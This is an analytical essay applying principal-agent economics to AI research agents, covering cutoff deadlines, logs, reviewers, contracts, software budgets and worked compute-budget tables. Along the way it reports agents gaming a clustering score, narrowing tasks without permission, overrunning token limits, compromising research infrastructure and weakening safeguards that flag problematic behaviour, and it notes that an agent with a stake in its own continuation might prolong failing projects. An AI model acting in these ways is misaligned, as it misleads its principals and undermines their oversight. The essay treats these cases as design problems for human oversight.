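An AI agent makes some of the theory's assumptions easier to meet. Software can enforce its budget, a log can record its work, and the principal can test copies of it before she spends much money. Other assumptions fail or become doubtful. There is little evidence that payment affects how a language model behaves, an agent can change the question it is working on without telling the principal, and it can do damage that costs far more than the computing it uses.

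### Measuring the bias on copies

To set the deadline in the cutoff rule, the principal has to know how biased the agent is. A human agent remembers being tested and has only a few projects to be tested on. With an AI agent, she can start a hundred identical copies, tell each that a project has a 7 percent chance of being good, and count how many stop. In the running example, an unbiased copy would stop at 7 percent and a biased one would continue. She can find the agent's stopping belief by repeating the test at other probabilities.

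This measurement may not apply to the real project. The copies may recognize the test, and small changes in the set-up can matter a lot. In the broken-search tests described earlier, turning on one model's reasoning mode made it give up on the tool far more often. She would have to repeat the measurement whenever she changed the model, the prompt or the software.

The cutoff rule also relies on agents with weak projects to quit before the deadline. Many AI agents don't act on their beliefs this way and have kept searching after judging one result after another useless. If every agent in the running example worked until someone stopped it, the 16.5-week deadline would bring the principal 17.3 weeks of outside earnings, down from 18.3, while a plain order to stop after 12 weeks would bring her 17.9. She should therefore offer the longer deadline only to an agent she has seen quit on its own.

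Training can improve an agent's judgment of its chances of success. Lin and colleagues fine-tuned a small model on examples, which raised its accuracy at telling whether a task was feasible from 25.5 to about 90 percent. Predicting the remaining cost was harder, and even after further training, only 47 percent of the model's predicted ranges contained the true figure. Buying a more capable model may not help much, because success at the tasks correlated only weakly (about 0.35) with accuracy at judging feasibility. Better judgment doesn't make an agent act on it, but software can act on the agent's estimates instead.

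### What a log is worth

The principal delegates because the agent knows things that she doesn't. If a log records every test and its outcome, a fresh copy of the model can read it and give its own estimate of the project's chances. Because the fresh copy took no part in the earlier decisions, consulting it is like bringing in a new manager, but costs far less.

This information has limited value. In the running example, learning the agent's prior exactly would improve on the cutoff rule by 0.13 of a week's earnings if the agent is mildly biased and by 0.48 if it is strongly biased. For a project that costs $12,000 a week, those gains are about $1,600 and $5,800. Having a fresh copy read a log would cost much less than that, but a week of an expert's time would probably cost more.

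A reader of the logs can also tell which work tested the project. In one run at Amazon, Chandran and colleagues lost 11 of 30 experiments because the evaluation program ran out of time, so those failures were not evidence against the ideas being tested. Logs also make it harder for the agent to present an unsuccessful test as a repair.

With saved states, the principal can find out how an abandoned project would have turned out, which firms almost never learn. She can pick some stopped projects at random, restart them from where they ended and see how many succeed. If many do, her deadline is too short. This makes sense mainly for cheap projects. Chandran and colleagues likewise found that their choice of safeguard depended on cost. The two systems at Amazon differed about 760-fold in the cost of an experiment, and checking an experiment in advance was worthwhile only on the expensive one.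 On the cheap one, they could simply undo a bad change afterwards.

### Results that are hard to fake

The sliding deadline needs results that both parties can trust, and computer-checked proofs come closest. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) reports that OpenAI released a batch of AI-generated mathematics on October 6, 2026, with formal versions of many proofs. OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts the next day because a sign error had undermined one argument and the work that depended on it. A principal who had granted an extension for each manuscript would have rewarded the same mistake several times. Results that depend on one another should count as one result until someone has checked the argument they share.

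A test that the agent can't edit helps, but the agent may still find a shortcut to passing it. One Amazon system sorted books into groups and scored each group by how similar its books were. The agent raised the score by allowing more codes, which split the catalog into groups too small to use. The researchers then limited the number of levels and added a measure of usability. After those changes, none of the 15 runs met all three of their criteria at once.

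A reviewer built on the same model as the agent may miss the same errors the agent missed. Suppose an agent submits 100 results, 40 of them false, and every reviewer accepts the 60 true ones. An independent reviewer who misses one false result in eight lets 5 through, so about 8 percent of the accepted results are false. If a reviewer built on the same model misses three in eight, 15 get through, and one accepted result in five is false. More reviewers of the same kind help little if they all miss the same 15.

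A reviewer can share an agent's errors without being lenient. In the two case studies by Kirgis and colleagues, the agents' own reviewer was harsher than an outside AI reviewer. The principal can measure both problems by planting known errors in finished work and counting how many each reviewer finds.

### Who responds to payment

Recent work on contracts for AI mostly concerns payments to the company that runs the model. Sreenivas and Larson (2026), in *Contracting for LLM Delegation*, study a client who sees the output's quality but not which model or how many tokens the service used. If she pays by the token, the service earns more from long answers and needless reasoning, and it may secretly use a cheaper model. They propose paying the service a share of the output's value instead.

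In their model, x tokens produce quality M × (1 − exp(−kx)), where M is the best the model can do and k is how quickly it gets there. If c is the cost of a token relative to the value of a point of quality, the service uses the model only if its share is above

τ = c/(Mk)

With a share of α, it buys tokens until quality reaches M × (1 − τ/α). If only one model is available, the client does best by offering a share equal to the square root of τ.

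Suppose a cheap model can reach 60 percent accuracy with a τ of 0.02, and an expensive one can reach 80 percent with a τ of 0.05. The service will switch to the expensive model only for a share of at least 36 percent.

| Model she pays for | Service's share | Accuracy | What the client keeps, in points of accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheap | 14% | 51.5% | 44.2 |
| Expensive | 36% | 69.0% | 44.0 |

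The client is slightly better off with the worse answers, because the better ones would cost her too large a share.

Sreenivas and Larson tested the theory in simulations based on the measured performance of real models. Simple learning algorithms played the client and the service, and settled close to the contract the theory predicted. This suggests that a client and a service could find the contract by trial and error. It doesn't show that a language model would work differently for money, because the party being paid is a business. *Adaptive Contracts for Cost-Effective AI Delegation* (2026) also treats the provider as the agent. In that paper, the client commits to a plan for deciding, after each inspection of the output, whether to pay for another inspection.

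*Incentive-Responsive Agents* (2026) makes two criticisms of this literature. First, existing contracts cover a single task or service, whereas a personal AI agent may work for someone for weeks. Second, a contract is an incentive only if the agent's way of choosing actions can respond to it, so researchers should measure the response instead of assuming it. The paper proposes treating an agent's memory, reputation and length of service as part of the contract, so that the agent has something to lose. This could backfire in a research project, because an agent with a stake in its own continuation has a new reason to keep a failing project open.

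Some theory models an agent that responds to payments while it learns. In *Principal-Agent Bandit Games with Self-Interested and Exploratory Learning Agents* (Liu and Ratliff, 2025), the agent tracks what each option has earned on average, adds any payment the principal offers for it, and picks the option with the highest total. If its current approach has averaged 0.6 and an alternative 0.4, the principal has to offer just over 0.2 to get it to switch. She doesn't know these averages, and the agent sometimes picks another option at random, but she can learn what to pay so that her average loss per round shrinks toward zero. Liu and Ratliff have online shoppers in mind, and their description of the agent would not fit the small models that ignored a price on each search until their last permitted action.

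The results on bonuses and penalties therefore apply most directly to the company that supplies the agent. A developer can also use training rewards to change how a model behaves, but the principal usually gets the model after that training ends.

### Budgets that software enforces

An engineering team left four research agents running without a spending limit. Two of them asked each other for clarification for eleven days and ran up a $47,000 bill. Ye and Tan (2026), in *Agent Contracts*, use this case to argue for two kinds of limit. A soft limit shows the agent how much of its budget remains. A hard limit is a separate program that adds up spending after each step and halts the agent when the money is gone. They point out that penalties make little sense for an agent that exists for only one task, so the program stops it instead.

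An agent can still exceed a hard limit, because the program counts the tokens a step used only when the step is finished. One agent with a limit of 40,000 tokens had used 56,000 by the time the program halted it.

Ye and Tan also had agents solve 70 programming problems with and without limits. The limits reduced average use from 34,606 tokens per problem to 3,461. The share of problems solved fell from 60.0 to 52.9 percent, a difference that could be due to chance. If the drop is real, the limits saved about 440,000 tokens for each solution lost. Average use was far below the 50,000-token limit, so much of the saving may have come from reminders about the budget and from allowing three rounds of revision instead of six.

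A software limit binds the agent but not the principal, who can raise it whenever she likes. This matters little under the cutoff rule, because she doesn't want to extend the deadline when it comes. It matters more for promises that she would later want to break, such as a promise not to act on what the agent tells her. Because a fresh copy of an AI agent doesn't remember a broken promise, it won't trust her less next time, as a human agent would. She therefore loses little by breaking her word, and the agent has less reason to rely on it.

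### Many copies and a moving question

The basic models assume one agent and one fixed project, but The Rundown AI reports that more than two-thirds of OpenAI researchers averaged a daily peak of at least four agents running at once. An agent that can start helpers could get around its budget by giving each helper a new budget. Ye and Tan prevent this by requiring that the helpers' budgets never total more than the budget of the agent that started them.

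It is harder to judge how much a group of copies has learned. Suppose a principal starts with a 50 percent belief that a project can succeed, and ten copies each spend a week on it without success. If they tested ten different things, they have done ten weeks of useful work, and the belief should fall to 12 percent. If they all ran much the same test, they have done only about one week's worth, and the belief should still be 45 percent. Both cases cost the same, so a principal who measures progress by spending could abandon a project that nobody has properly tested.

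Copies of an AI system also make poor independent advisers because they can share the same errors. If one copy's estimate of a project's chances is typically off by 10 percentage points, the average of ten independent estimates would be off by about 3. If half of the error (measured by its variance) is common to all the copies, the average of ten is off by 7.4 points, and adding more copies can't reduce that below 7.1. Consulting a different model or a person may improve the estimate more than adding another hundred copies.

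Agents can also change the project itself. Lee and colleagues found that they sometimes narrow the task without permission. Under a sliding deadline, an agent that does this can earn extensions for answering an easier question. The principal should write down what counts as a result before the project starts, keep the definition where the agent can't edit it, and have the checker compare each result with it.

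### A compute budget, worked out

OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), published in November, gives an idea of what research agents cost and how often they succeed. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports its main figures. In October, the median researcher's agents used $2,400 of computing a day at list prices. At the 90th percentile the figure was $23,000. Agents completed the following shares of delegated tasks without human help:

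| Time the task would take a person | March | October |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

OpenAI cautioned that researchers may have changed what they delegate, so the increase does not measure ability alone. Success rates also varied by type of work, from 79 percent for monitoring training runs to 25 percent for writing the code that runs finished models.

These differences affect how much can be learned from a failure. Suppose a task has a 50 percent chance of being possible, and the agent succeeds at possible tasks at the rates above. After one failure, the chance that the task is possible drops to 17 percent for a monitoring task but only to 43 percent for the other kind of coding, which would need five or six independent failures to reach 17 percent. A single limit on failed attempts would be wrong for at least one of these two kinds of task.

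The running example now becomes a budget for a project that uses $2,400 of computing a day, or $12,000 in a five-day week. A good project produces a result that passes an independent check every five weeks on average, and each is worth $120,000 to the principal. A bad project produces one every 20 weeks, but it leads nowhere and is worth nothing. The discount rate, the range of priors and the agent's benefit-cost ratio of 1.5 are the same as before. The rule has three parts:

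- The agent starts with $208,000, enough for 17.4 weeks.
- Each independently checked result adds $111,000, or 9.2 weeks.
- When the balance reaches zero, the software stops the agent.

The extension comes from the formula given earlier, ln(4)/0.15. The starting amount needs a new stopping rule, because a bad project can now produce results too:

stopping odds = μ/((1 + μ)η)

Here μ is the positive number that solves r = μ(λ1 − λ0) − λ0 × (1 − (λ0/λ1)^μ), which is 0.221 in this example. The principal stops at odds of 0.181 and the agent at 0.121. The threshold prior is still 0.62, or odds of 1.633, so the deadline is ln(1.633/0.121)/0.15, or about 17.4 weeks. (The 16 weeks used earlier for such a project was a round figure.)

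The next table shows how the budget changes with the assumptions. In the last two columns, the agent works until the software stops it.

| Case | Starting allowance | Added per checked result | Good projects that the rule stops | Average spending on a bad project |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As above | $208,000 (17.4 weeks) | $111,000 | 7% | $387,000 |
| Agent's ratio is 1.5 or 3, equally likely | $169,000 (14.1 weeks) | $111,000 | 12% | $313,000 |
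| One checked result in five is false | $197,000 (16.4 weeks) | $84,000 | 9% | $454,000 |
| Running costs halved | $154,000 (25.7 weeks) | $55,000 | 2% | $287,000 |
| Agent never quits on its own | $137,000 (11.4 weeks) | $111,000 | 18% | $254,000 |

If the principal doesn't know how biased the agent is, she should shorten the deadline. She would choose 17.4 weeks for an agent with a ratio of 1.5 and 12.5 weeks for one with a ratio of 3. The best compromise is closer to 12.5 weeks, because a strongly biased agent is more likely to still be working when the deadline arrives.

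False results mainly shorten the extension granted for each result. In the table, they arrive once every 32 weeks on any project, good or bad, so one result in five is false when half the projects are good. Each result is therefore weaker evidence, and the extension falls from 9.2 weeks to 7.0. A principal who overlooked false results and kept the original rule would spend an average of $836,000 on a bad project.

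Halving the running costs makes the run almost 50 percent longer. A good project earns $24,000 a week. If a week costs $12,000, the net gain is also $12,000, so the principal's benefit-cost ratio is 1. If a week costs $6,000, the net gain is $18,000 and the ratio is 3. She can then continue until the chance that the project is good falls to about 6 percent instead of 15, so she abandons far fewer good projects.

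However, the starting allowance in dollars falls by a quarter, because each week costs half as much. Cheaper computing justifies longer runs, but not necessarily a bigger budget for each one. It may still raise total spending, because it makes more projects worth starting.

If the work can be divided, she could instead keep paying $12,000 a week and run the agent twice as fast. The starting allowance would then be about $176,000, enough for 14.7 weeks, in which the agent would do as much work as in 29.4 weeks at the old pace. She would allow more work than at the old pace because the payoff would come sooner.

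The weekly cost in these calculations covers only computing, but people's time costs money too. OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (September 2026) found that more than half of the successful tasks in the four-to-eight-hour range had needed at least one human intervention. If $4,000 of the $12,000 a week paid for supervision, halving the price of computing would reduce the weekly cost only to $8,000, and the deadline would be 22.7 weeks instead of 25.7.

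When chips are scarce, running an agent longer also keeps them from other work. When OpenAI restricted work on its Astra models in August, the computing those models used for one kind of training fell by 59.2 percent in a week, and other models took up about 85 percent of the freed computing. If a principal has other projects waiting for the same chips, a lower bill doesn't by itself justify a longer run.

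### Harm outside the project

In the models, a failing project can do no worse than waste money. AI agents can cause other damage, and how much they cause has little to do with how much computing they have used. On July 20, 2026, after discovering that agents had compromised its research infrastructure, OpenAI temporarily shut down a service used for training. It also paused one kind of training on its latest models for two weeks. Separately, EconoTimes reports that two of OpenAI's internal coding agents had weakened safeguards meant to flag problematic AI behavior.

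A principal can include this risk as an extra weekly cost. Suppose each week of work carries a 1 in 500 chance of an incident that costs $3 million. That raises the average weekly cost by $6,000, from $12,000 to $18,000, and her benefit-cost ratio falls from 1 to 1/3. If the agent ignores the risk, its ratio stays at 1.5, and their preferences differ so much that she should give it no discretion. She should stop it if 4.1 weeks pass without a checked result.

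A short deadline gives the principal little protection, though, because an incident can happen on the first day. Restricting what the agent can reach may protect her better and require her to give up less. The table shows the chance of an incident if no result extends the run, assuming that restrictions prevent nine out of ten incidents without slowing the work.

| Arrangement | Deadline | Chance of an incident before it |
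|---|---|---|
| She ignores the risk | 17.4 weeks | 3.4% |
| She shortens the deadline | 4.1 weeks | 0.8% |
| She restricts the agent's access | 15.8 weeks | 0.3% |

Real restrictions slow the work, at least at first. OpenAI's training fell sharply while its teams adapted to the new controls. But in this example the principal could accept a considerable delay and still do better than by stopping every project after four weeks.
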